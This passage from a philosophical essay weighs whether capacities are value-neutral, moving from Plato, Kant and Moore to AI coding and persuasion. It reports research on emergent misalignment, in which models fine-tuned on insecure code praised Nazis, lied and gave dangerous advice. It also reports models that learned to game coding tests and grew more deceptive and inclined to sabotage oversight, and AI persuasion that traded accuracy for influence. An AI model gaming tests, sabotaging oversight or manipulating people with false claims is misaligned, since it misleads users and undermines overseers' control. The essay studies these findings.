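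Plato's strongest complaint about rhetoric was of this kind. After refuting Gorgias, Socrates says that rhetoric is a branch of flattery, not an art, and that it is related to justice as cookery is to medicine. Cookery aims at pleasure and pretends to know which foods are good for the body. Socrates adds that if a cook and a doctor competed before a jury of boys, the doctor would starve. Barney points out that on this view harmful use is the default for rhetoric, and that Isocrates and Aristotle answered the much weaker complaint that people can sometimes abuse it.

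She finds a better idea in their writing and calls it presumptive goodness. A presumptive good is good by its own nature and so normally has good effects, though people can abuse it. Her examples are bicycles, which are good in this way, and jet skis, which are bad. Both pass the misuse test because people can put either to the opposite use, but they differ in their usual effects.

Aristotle held that things that are true and better are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". If so, rhetoric is easier to use for good ends than for bad ones. But he also allowed that some audiences are beyond instruction, and that judges in private lawsuits, who have nothing at stake, tend to surrender to whoever pleases them. Gorgias admitted under questioning that the orator out-persuades the doctor only among people who know nothing about medicine. Perhaps both were right about some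 audiences. In that case, whether rhetoric is easier to use for good ends depends on the audience, and finding out requires evidence.

Philosophers of technology have had much the same argument about artefacts. In "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014), Joseph Pitt defended the claim that artefacts do not contain values. A well-known counterexample is the story that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the roads to the Long Island beaches to keep out buses, and with them poor and black New Yorkers. Historians have questioned the story. Pitt answered that however closely we examine such a bridge, we see only building materials, and that the values belonged to Moses and the people around him.

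Boaz Miller replied in "Is Technology Value-Neutral?" (2021) that we can identify values in artefacts from their material properties, and that these values matter because artefacts last. A bridge too low for buses would keep stopping them after its builder had died, regardless of what later drivers thought of him.

David Morrow (2014) criticized a different version of neutrality, which holds that a technology can do harm on balance only if its users have vicious preferences. He argued that a new technology can create or worsen a problem that nobody wants by making it more rewarding not to cooperate. Suppose a better net lets each boat in a village catch twice as many fish. None of the fishermen wishes the others ill, and each would be foolish to go without the net while the rest use it, but the stock collapses when they all use it. Morrow added that technologies can encourage short-sightedness,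 because people discount future benefits too steeply.

Michael Klenk (2021) explains the values an artefact embodies in terms of its affordances, the actions it makes more likely in given circumstances. On his account, we can identify these values without guessing at the designer's intentions, and they can change when the circumstances do.

Defenders of neutrality can reasonably answer all three. It is a causal fact that a net or a bridge makes some action easier, but calling the result bad requires a value from elsewhere. The same net does no damage in a village with enforced fishing quotas, so the fault seems to lie in the absence of quotas. And if affordances depend on the surroundings, as Klenk says, it is odd to attribute the values to the artefact alone.

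I don't think an assessor has to decide who is right about where values are.

She wants to know what will happen if people get the object, not whether it contains values. An object can be neutral in Pitt's sense and still be used for harm nine times out of ten. She should learn from the defenders that a lean towards one end holds only in particular circumstances, and that she has to state those circumstances.

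### The check in two parts

An assessor can therefore look for two things:

- **Possible misuse.** She describes the capacity without mentioning an end, then looks for a case in which someone exercises it fully and competently for a bad end, and another in which someone does so for a good one. If she can't find the bad case, as with practical wisdom or consideration, her description probably already includes a governing disposition, and she should separate the two before measuring anything.
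- **Ease of use for each end.** She compares how much effort, further knowledge and help from others each end requires, in the circumstances in which people will really have the capacity.

A capacity is fully neutral only if it can serve opposite ends and does not make one much easier to achieve than the other. Strength may come close. Many capacities that can be misused will still turn out to favor one end.

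Whether a capacity favours harm or benefit depends on how much it adds to what people can already do, not on which task is easier. Medical training adds much more to what a would-be healer can do than to what most poisoners can do, because people with no training can already poison each other but hardly any of them can treat a burst appendix. Training therefore favours healing, even though making a person ill is easier than curing him. By contrast, a list of the alarm codes for every house in a street favours harm, because it adds little for the residents, who know their own codes, and a great deal for a burglar.

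How much weight each part deserves depends on how many people will have the capacity and how bad its worst use is. The lean matters most when there are a million users and the harms are modest, because it shapes what most of them do. A favourable lean gives little reassurance if there is only one user, or if a single misuse would be a disaster. For example, medicine leans towards healing, but that doesn't protect the patients of a doctor who has decided to kill them.

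## Working out how a capacity and a disposition combine in value

A doctor who has decided to kill her patients is more dangerous the more medicine she knows. Calling her skill neutral doesn't explain this, because it means only that she can use the skill to heal or to kill, which would still be true if expert poisoners did no more damage than clumsy ones. To judge the value of her skill, we also need to know how her level of skill combines with her intentions.

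### Kant's cold-blooded villain

In the best-known treatment, *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant claimed that nothing is good without limitation except a good will. He thought talents such as understanding and wit, and qualities of temperament such as courage and persistence, are good in some respects but can become "extremely evil and harmful" if the will that uses them is not good. He said the same about power, wealth, honour and even health.

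Self-control and sober reflection are harder cases because they seem to be part of a person's inner worth. Kant noted that ancient philosophers had praised them without reservation, but he thought their value also depends on a good will. He wrote that a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him far more dangerous and also "immediately more abominable in our eyes".

The claim about danger is easy to accept because it concerns effects. A kidnapper who panics leaves fingerprints and forgets where he told the family to leave the ransom, while a calm one gets away with it. The claim about abomination is supposed to hold whatever the effects are. If both kidnappers fail because a bridge is closed, the calm one should still strike us as worse.

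Perhaps he does, but his calmness may only be a sign of indifference. Someone who can threaten a child calmly probably doesn't care about the child, and that indifference is a fault in his will. If we learned that he was calm only because he had taken a sedative, we might think no worse of him than of his nervous colleague. An assessor of danger can leave this question open, since she needs only the claim about effects.

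Plato had described the same pattern in the *Euthydemus*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1924). Socrates gets Cleinias to agree that good things are no use to people who don't use them, just as a carpenter gains nothing from tools and timber if he does no carpentry. They also agree that using good things wrongly is worse than not using them. So a person with no sense is better off poor, weak, slow and even cowardly, because he will then do less and make fewer mistakes. Socrates concludes that the things we call goods are greater goods when wisdom guides their use, but "greater evils than their opposites" when ignorance does, and that the better they serve ignorance, the worse they are.

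For Plato the guide is knowledge and for Kant it is the will, and an assessor has reason to care about both. Suppose a general sincerely wants to save a city but is wrong about where the enemy is. He will lose more soldiers if he is energetic and persuasive than if he is lazy and nobody listens to him.

### No value, instrumental value and conditional value

Socrates adds that in themselves these goods are worth nothing. People who say that a capacity is "only a tool" often seem to mean something similar, but they may be making any of these claims:

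- The capacity has no value, good or bad.
- It has instrumental value, which comes from its effects.
- It is a conditional good, which is good only when a further condition holds.

Plato's argument supports the first claim only in a very restricted sense. He denies that strength has value apart from what guides it, but on his account it matters a great deal how strong a foolish person is. It doesn't follow from his view that a powerful tool needs no more attention than a weak one, even though neither has value "in itself".

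The second claim is true of nearly every capacity and is less informative than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reports that philosophers disagree about how to describe something that has a good effect and a worse bad one. Some call it both instrumentally good and instrumentally bad. Others call it instrumentally good only if its effects are good overall, and others also count what it prevents. System B, the imaginary flaw-finder, sells the flaws it finds, which makes money for its owner and exposes hospitals to attack. On the first usage, one can truthfully report that its skill has instrumental value without mentioning that the skill does more harm than good.

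Raz's definition allows possible uses to count, which can lead to the same selective reporting. Developers can praise a new capability for the cures or repairs it makes possible, but anyone who credits it with good uses that never happen should also count against it the harmful uses that never happen.

The third claim differs from the others because a conditional good need not be a means to anything. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, distinguished whether we value a thing as an end or as a means from whether it has its value in itself or gets it from another source. Philosophers often treat these as one question. People want happiness for its own sake, for example, but Kant thought it is good only in someone with a good will, so for him it is an end whose value is conditional.

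Korsgaard's later paper, *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (1986), traces how one condition rests on another in Kant's account. A means is good only if its end is good. Ends that morality does not require are good only if they contribute to happiness, and happiness is good only with a good will. Intelligence and calmness also need a good will to direct them. On this account, a talent can meet one condition and fail a further one. A forger's steady hand is a good means to a convincing banknote, and the banknote may even make him happy, but he lacks the good will that would make his happiness good.

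Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepted the separation but corrected part of it. Korsgaard had treated "instrumental" as describing how people value things, but Langton pointed out that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew what it could do. Instrumental value is therefore one kind of value that things get from another source, and they have it whether or not anyone appreciates it. The same should be true of harm. A model's ability to write convincing threats can be dangerous even if its developer never wanted it and hasn't noticed it.

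Korsgaard also distinguished between a thing being good of its kind and being a good kind of thing. A high test score shows only that a capability, like Raz's knife, is good of its kind. Conditional goodness concerns whether the capability is good to have at all.

Calling a capacity a "conditional good" leaves open what happens when the condition fails. Its value may only disappear, like that of a key to a demolished house. Raz thought this happens to autonomy when someone uses it to do wrong. Or the capacity may become bad, as Kant thought talents can, in the way that a copy of your house key is bad in a burglar's hands. An assessor who hears that a capability "is only good in the right hands" should therefore ask whether it is useless or harmful in the wrong ones.

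She should also ask whom it is good for. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of John, a villain whose health is good for him. One can agree and still say that, given his villainy, it is bad that he is healthy. Similarly, a better lock-picking technique benefits the burglar who learns it, and one can accept this while wishing he hadn't learned it.

### Multiplying capacity by will

We can represent what Plato and Kant describe with simple multiplication. Suppose we score a capacity from zero upwards, and score the direction of the will as +5 when it is good, −5 when it is bad, and 0 when the person leaves the capacity unused, like the carpenter who does no carpentry. The value of having the capacity is then the product of the two scores.

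| Capacity | Good will (+5) | Capacity unused (0) | Bad will (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | −20 |

More capacity is better with a good will and worse with a bad one. The difference in value between the two wills grows from 10 points at capacity 1 to 40 points at capacity 4, so reforming a bad will matters four times as much in the most capable person here as in the least capable.

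Speed and direction combine in a similar way for a driver trying to get home. She can read her speed from the dashboard and her heading from a compass, each without knowing the other. But she can't tell whether going faster would help unless she knows both, because accelerating makes things worse if she is driving away from home.

The two factors can thus be measured separately, but they are not *separable in value*, which would require more of one to be better, or worse, whatever the level of the other. This is because the direction of a will can be negative, and extra capacity then does harm. If the direction could only be positive or zero, the factors would still multiply, but extra capacity would at worst be useless, and one could recommend it to everybody without looking at their intentions.

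Nobody can really score a will as +5, because moral character has no agreed unit. *The Good Will*, a paper on Kant's ethics, notes that even he never explicitly said what a good will is. The main result doesn't depend on the numbers. It requires only that the stronger of two capacities be better with a good will and worse with a bad one. The claim that reform matters exactly four times as much does depend on the numbers, so it is only an illustration.

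The table also simplifies in ways that could mislead an assessor. It would give a good will with no capacity a score of zero, whereas Kant said that a good will which achieved nothing, despite its greatest efforts, would still "shine like a jewel". He thought that usefulness could neither add to its worth nor reduce it. So the table can represent only what a capacity contributes, not how good or bad a person is.

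A small amount of skill can do harm even when the intentions are good. Someone who knows just enough first aid to move an injured climber may do him more harm than someone who knows none and waits for help. A well-meaning system that can write a software repair but can't tell whether it breaks something else poses the same risk. For some tasks, then, the values in the column for a good will should start below zero and become positive only when the person or system is competent.

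The table's most serious simplification is treating capacity and will as independent. Kant observed that power, wealth and even health make people bold, and often arrogant as a result, unless a good will corrects their influence. If he is right, extra capacity can change the will that directs it. A clerk who is scrupulous with petty cash may behave differently when he controls the whole budget, so his record is weak evidence of how he would use that control.

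### What addition would imply

Adding the two scores instead would make more capacity an improvement even when the will is bad. A good will would score 6, 7 and 9 at the three levels of capacity, and a bad will would score −4, −3 and −1. Training a gang of incompetent kidnappers would therefore count as improving them. A villain at capacity 6 would score +1, so having him would be better than having nobody.

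Addition would also make a good will worth 10 points more than a bad one, however capable the person was. A general's loyalty would matter no more than a private's. These results seem clearly wrong for a capacity that someone is going to use.

G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities is a general reason to distrust adding values. Under this principle, we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example was the consciousness of a beautiful object. He thought this consciousness had great value, although consciousness and the object had little or none separately.

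W. D. Ross gave another example, closer to the present problem. He considered a good person and a bad person, one of whom is happy and the other unhappy, and thought it better for the good person to be the happy one. Both arrangements contain the same amounts of virtue, vice, happiness and unhappiness, so adding up the parts can't explain the difference in value.

The same exercise works with capacities in place of happiness. Suppose one person has a good will, valued at 5, and another has a bad will, valued at −5. One of them has capacity 4 and the other has capacity 1. If we add each person's will and capacity, the total for the two people is 5 whoever has the greater capacity. If we multiply them, the total is 15 when the good person has the greater capacity and −15 when the bad person does. Anyone who thinks it matters which of them has the greater capacity is therefore rejecting addition,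 at least for this pair of factors.

Moore's principle shows only that addition may fail. It doesn't show that multiplication is right, and his remarks suggest that he expected no general formula at all. It also allows different accounts of where the value changes. Hurka, in *Value Theory*, describes two:

- On the *holistic* interpretation, each part keeps its value, and the combination has some further value or disvalue of its own. A fraudster's intelligence is still good, but intelligence combined with fraud is bad enough to outweigh it.
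- On the *variability* interpretation, the parts themselves change in value. The fraudster's intelligence is no longer good.

Kant's statement that talents can become evil sounds more like the second interpretation. Hurka points out that the two can always give the same overall values, so someone who wants only the overall value needn't choose between them.

Some philosophers still think that value is fundamentally additive. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes attempts by Fred Feldman and others to identify "basic" states, such as a particular person's pleasure to a particular degree, and to find the value of a world by adding those states alone. This view can be consistent with the table. Suppose that every flaw B sells causes one unit of suffering, so that selling ten flaws causes ten units and selling ninety causes ninety. We can find the total by simple addition, and B's skill still makes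 things worse because B is selling the flaws.

The argument about effects therefore doesn't depend on Moore. A capacity and a will usually produce little good or harm without each other, so they don't contribute separate amounts. Organic unities are needed only for claims like Kant's that the villain's coolness makes him worse even before it has any effect.

Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) is more useful for spotting the mistake in practice. Kagan examines a common method in ethics, which compares two cases that differ in a single factor. James Rachels, for example, imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do so but finds the child already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. Kagan objected that this inference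 assumes a factor that matters anywhere must matter everywhere. That would be plausible if each factor added a fixed amount to the total, but if factors can multiply or otherwise interact, a factor may make no difference in one case and a large difference in another.

Kagan wrote about the moral status of acts, but people can make the same mistake about capabilities. Suppose a developer gives a weak flaw-finding system and a strong one to the same conscientious maintainers. The strong one leads to many more repairs, and the developer reports that greater skill improves security. The experiment is well controlled, since only the skill varied, but it shows only what skill does when conscientious maintainers direct it. It doesn't show what would happen if criminals had the two systems, and wouldn't even if the developer repeated it with another thousand maintainers.

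### Whether a villain's intelligence is worth something anyway

Perfectionists have a good reply to some of this. They hold that knowledge, difficult achievements and other human excellences are good in themselves, not only because people enjoy or use them. If so, a talent has some value whatever its effects, and calling it merely a conditional good overlooks that value.

Many of them ground this in human nature. On Aristotle's version, as Hurka describes it, humans are fundamentally rational, so the best life is the most rational one. Hurka asks whether someone who carries out a complex plan to hurt many people exercises rationality any less than if the plan benefited them. He raises this as a problem for perfectionists who want to derive moral virtue from rationality, because it suggests that vice can be just as rational. It also suggests that whatever value there is in exercising rational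 powers is present in the wrongdoer.

The standards that perfectionists use for achievement support the same conclusion. Hurka reports that many perfectionists give special value to goals that extend over long periods and many people, and that require a hierarchy of smaller goals. A twenty-year fraud involving false companies in a dozen countries meets those standards better than most honest careers do.

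One could avoid this by saying that true rationality includes pursuing the good. Hurka replies that this gives up the attempt to ground all goods in human nature, since it assumes that some goods are independent of it. Like defining lock-picking so that no burglar can do it, this also makes it true by definition that anyone who doesn't pursue the good lacks the capacity.

Ordinary reactions give the perfectionist some support. People who would never defend a bank robbery can admire its planning. The Gifford lecture *Moral Goodness* allows for this by holding that some things are good in the sense of deserving admiration without being morally good. Hurka draws on a similar mixed reaction to punishment, arguing that if the right response to someone's deserved pain is sombre and not simply pleased, the pain must still be bad as pain. By the same reasoning, if some admiration for the robbers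 is appropriate, their intelligence must still be good as intelligence. That would favour the holistic interpretation over Kant's apparent view. But not every crime produces a mixed reaction, and few people feel any admiration for a skilful torturer.

The perfectionist's point can be put into the table. Suppose that each unit of capacity has one point of value of its own, whatever anyone does with it. The value of having the capacity is then:

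*value = capacity × (direction of will + 1)*

With a bad will of −5, the three levels now score −4, −8 and −16. Each is less bad than before, but more capacity still makes things worse. More capacity makes things better only when the will is barely bad, with a score between −1 and 0. An elaborate practical joke that wastes ten minutes of somebody's time might be such a case, since the ingenuity could be worth more than the annoyance, and a cleverer joke could be better.

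To reverse the result for the serious villain, the perfectionist would have to value each unit of capacity at more than 5 points, so the brilliance of the villain's plan would outweigh the harm to his victims. Hurka doesn't support this. He thinks compassion for someone's pain can't be as good as the pain is bad, and it would be strange if the ingenuity used to cause the pain could be. A perfectionist needn't accept even the extra point, because some pluralists hold that excellent activities have little worth by themselves and become valuable mainly when combined with something else, such as pleasure in the activity. One could require decent aims as well.

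The extra point also may not apply to AI systems. Some perfectionists extend the theory to animals and plants, whose good lies in developing their own natures, but a flaw-finding model isn't a living thing with a nature to develop in that sense. Counting its skill as good in itself would require a further argument.

Even if perfectionists are right, the value they describe can't settle a judgement of danger. That judgement is about how likely and how severe the harm is, and the extra point reduces neither. The villain with capacity 4 does 20 points of harm in both versions of the table, although the second also gives him 4 points for excellence.

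The extra value could still affect what to do about a gifted fraudster. A court might stop him by keeping him away from other people's money, or by drugging him until he could no longer plan anything complicated. If the two measures protected the public equally well, a perfectionist would have a reason to choose the first that someone who valued his intelligence only as a means would not.

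## Applying the checks to coding, persuasion and strategic planning

Multiplying a capacity by a will assumes that the capacity can increase without changing the will. Kant doubted this was true of people because he thought power makes them arrogant. Developers can test it in AI systems by training a model in one skill and checking whether its conduct changes elsewhere. An assessor of coding, persuasion or planning therefore needs to find out whether the capacity can be described without mentioning a purpose, which purposes it serves most easily, and how training it affects the system's other dispositions.

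### Coding

Coding is easy to describe without mentioning its purpose. A tester can check whether a program meets its specification without knowing what anyone wants the program for. A script that copies every file on a computer to another machine may be used for backup or for theft, and the programming is equally good in both cases. Coding therefore passes the misuse test without difficulty.

Whether coding skill favours harmless or harmful ends depends on the kind of coding. General programming skill probably favours harmless ends, because many people want a booking system or payroll program they couldn't write themselves, while comparatively few want to rob anyone. Skill at writing exploits probably favours attackers, because once a flaw is known, an attacker needs only one unpatched machine, whereas defenders need someone to write a patch and everyone to install it. An assessor who reports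 a single score for "coding" averages over these differences.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) got an unexpected result when they *fine-tuned* models that already had safety training, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples they used, a user asked for help with a Python programming task, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The user hadn't asked for the flaw, and the assistant didn't warn them about it.

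The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. None of this was in the training examples. This spread from narrow bad training to broad bad conduct is called *emergent misalignment*.

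Betley and colleagues also trained two control groups:

- The "secure" models saw the same requests, but the assistant answered with secure code.
- The "educational" models saw the same insecure code, but this time the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security.

Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request explains the flaws without malice on the assistant's part, whereas unexplained flaws suggest that the assistant means harm.

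Dubiński and colleagues later found that the standard questions had missed some of the effect. They asked the eight original questions again, adding cues that resembled the training examples. For the models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversation, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python text. For the educational models, it was a note that the answer was for a class.

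| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to the standard questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversation | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversation | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
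| Educational insecure code | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | near zero | near zero |

The educational request therefore only partly protected GPT-4.1. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the cue. The secure models stayed aligned in both conditions. This result matters most for the question of neutrality because it shows that training a model to code need not make it misaligned.

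The exact percentages may be unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, or when the same judge uses a different threshold. It also notes that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Comparisons within one experiment, such as those in the table, are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

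### Why insecure code has this effect

Researchers disagree about the cause. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not after training them on good advice about the same subjects. To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many components, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million components, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The most effective one corresponded to what they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

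On this account, the model could already portray unpleasant characters, and the bad examples led it to act as one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar components in four models with public weights. They searched a million web documents from a training collection and retrieved stories about villains and domination.

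*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes instead that the bad examples wear away the earlier safety training, so the model returns to its earlier behavior. Giordani compared three versions of one model: before the training that made it a well-behaved assistant, after that training, and after further training on insecure code. The first and third gave similarly high probabilities to a reply in which the assistant wished it could kill dangerous people, while the second gave it a much lower probability.

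One of Wang and colleagues' experiments counts against this. It used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so there was no refusal training to erode. At first, this version gave bad answers in a few narrow areas but was not generally misaligned. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. However, it had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so Giordani could say the bad examples eroded that instead.

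Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training examples by comparing the activity each produced in the model before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more "evil" the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over twelve combinations of model and training data. When they told a model to play an evil character instead of fine-tuning it, distance made no difference. Reformatting the training examples without changing their content reduced the misalignment by about half on average.

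This is good evidence that the effect spreads unevenly and in partly predictable ways. The scores came from another AI model, which agreed only moderately with human raters, so the true relationship may differ somewhat. Distance seems better at explaining which prompts are affected than why the answers become malicious and not just wrong. The persona account is more useful for explaining the malice, and both accounts may be partly right.

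### A causal link

A *conceptual* link between a capacity and a disposition holds in every case because it follows from what the two are. For example, nobody can be considerate without caring about other people, because caring is part of being considerate. A *causal* link holds only under certain conditions, and changing those conditions can break it. Driving lessons may make a teenager overconfident, for instance, but a different instructor might avoid that.

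The link between insecure code and broad misalignment is causal. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the same insecure code but began every example with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which they left out when they tested the model. The model still wrote insecure code, but it was misaligned far less often on unrelated questions. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad code, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. A similar-looking sentence that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect.

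The remedy is imperfect, since Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way could still give misaligned answers under other instructions, including "You are a direct, honest assistant." Even so, two models can share a narrow habit but behave quite differently elsewhere, which couldn't happen if the link between the habit and the broader behavior were conceptual.

GPT-4o could write insecure code before it was fine-tuned, and Wang and colleagues had it write the flawed answers for one of their datasets. The fine-tuning changed what the model tended to do when a user asked for ordinary help. The experiments therefore show that training one disposition can change others, but they don't show that models that are better at coding have worse dispositions.

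Ordinary coding training can still go wrong if it rewards the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks by getting high scores without doing the work. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A developer who rewards a model when its code passes tests may therefore also teach it some dishonesty, if passing the tests is easier than solving the problem.

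Further training on harmless data can make a model look aligned on the standard questions without removing all of its misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 200 harmless examples were enough, by the usual measure, to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, it looked aligned on the standard questions and still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python cue. That rate is low, but a widely used coding assistant would encounter such cues all day.

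### Persuasion by reasons and by any means

"Persuasion" covers at least two activities. One is changing someone's mind by giving her true and relevant reasons that she can weigh for herself. The other is changing her mind by any means that works, which may include lying, flattery, threats to her pride, or leaving out whatever would have made her hesitate. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it.

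Manipulation differs from honest persuasion in how it treats the listener, and either can serve good or bad ends. A police negotiator might lie to a man on a bridge to keep him talking until help arrives, and a burglar might give his partner excellent, true reasons for breaking in through the side door. Both kinds of persuasion therefore pass the misuse test. Fuller drew a similar distinction between method and purpose when he argued that governing by published rules treats citizens with respect whatever the rules are for. Some ways of using a capacity can be objectionable in themselves, even if the capacity is neutral between ends.

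Explaining and persuading may be two capacities rather than one capacity under two dispositions, because people often have one without the other. A patient physics teacher may be bad at selling timeshares, and a successful swindler may be unable to explain why the sky is blue. If the skills are separable, an assessor should test each one separately.

But they also share a great deal. Somebody who knows which objection is worrying a listener can either answer it or distract the listener from it. Similarly, Aristotle's doctor can't learn what health is without learning what disease is. A persuader who can do both chooses based on what she is willing to do, which is a disposition.

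To test whether a particular system can persuade honestly, evaluators can forbid it from making false claims or applying pressure, then measure its persuasiveness again. If it persuades nearly as well as before, it has that ability, and any lying reflects its disposition. If its score falls sharply, the original test mostly measured something other than honest persuasion. No well-known large published experiment has done exactly this, but two by overlapping teams, with members from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, come close enough to be informative.

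### What the persuasion experiments found

The more recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled people. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants in four experiments. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

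Ordinary members of the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points, 8.2 points less than the AI systems did. The researchers also recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, still 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Forty-three of them came back after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and the gap was then 4.1 points.

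The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slow as the debaters'. Normally the AI wrote about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The restriction reduced the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%.

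The advantage also held for donations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to an AI system gave 21.3 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

When the researchers went back to participants in September 2026, typically about ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on willingness to donate. The participants were also strangers who had agreed to take part in a survey, and most people don't spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a chatbot set up to change their mind. So the experiments are strong evidence of how well AI can persuade people under favourable conditions, but weaker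 evidence of how well it would do so in an election.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier experiments, which examined what makes a model persuasive. They involved 76,977 people, 707 political issues and 466,769 factual claims, which the researchers checked with the help of an AI system whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point on average.

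Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system designed to be as persuasive as possible would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

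To test whether lying makes a model more persuasive, the researchers told one model to use made-up information. Its claims became about 2.5 percentage points less accurate, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. They found some evidence that the extra errors are a by-product of making so many claims. Since the instruction changed accuracy only a little, the test can't rule out that a model that lied more would be more persuasive.

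These results favour the view that persuasion is a single capacity and that a disposition determines how honestly a system uses it. Supplying many relevant-sounding claims works whether the claims are true or false. A system that made only claims it could support might lose some persuasiveness because it would run out of things to say, but it would probably keep most of it. This applies to written arguments about policy. Exploiting a lonely person's affection over several months may take a different skill, which neither study measured.

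Accuracy is also only a rough guide to honesty. A false claim may come from ignorance, and a persuader can mislead using only true statements, as when an estate agent lists a house's attractions but doesn't mention the subsidence.

### Whether persuasion favours the truth

Aristotle thought that true claims are easier to prove and believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives this a little support. In its debates on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when defending positions they already leaned towards. The paper presents this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But models can lean towards false positions, and subjective questions may have no agreed truth to compare those positions with.

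The larger 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are less encouraging. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). True and false claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, truth gives a persuader little advantage, and the side that can produce more claims will tend to win.

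Whoever controls the system therefore chooses which way it leans, and the effects can't be inferred from its persuasiveness score. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich rival, or could strengthen the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Some of the political advertising that AI replaces is already misleading, so an accurate AI advocate might be an improvement.

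Training for persuasiveness can also affect a system's other tendencies, depending on the method. In one method from the 2025 experiments, a second model predicted which of several replies would change a listener's mind the most, and the system sent that reply. With models the researchers had tuned themselves, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Another method, training models to imitate successful conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but had no significant effect on persuasion. As with insecure code, the link between the method and the change in accuracy is causal. A developer who rewarded accuracy and persuasion together might get both, though these experiments don't show how much less persuasive the system would be.

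### Planning, persistence and goal-directedness

Planning seems at first to be the purest example of what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to find steps that lead to a given goal. An evaluator can test this ability without judging the goal. A system that finds the quickest route between five warehouses shows the same ability whether the vans carry medicine or stolen phones.

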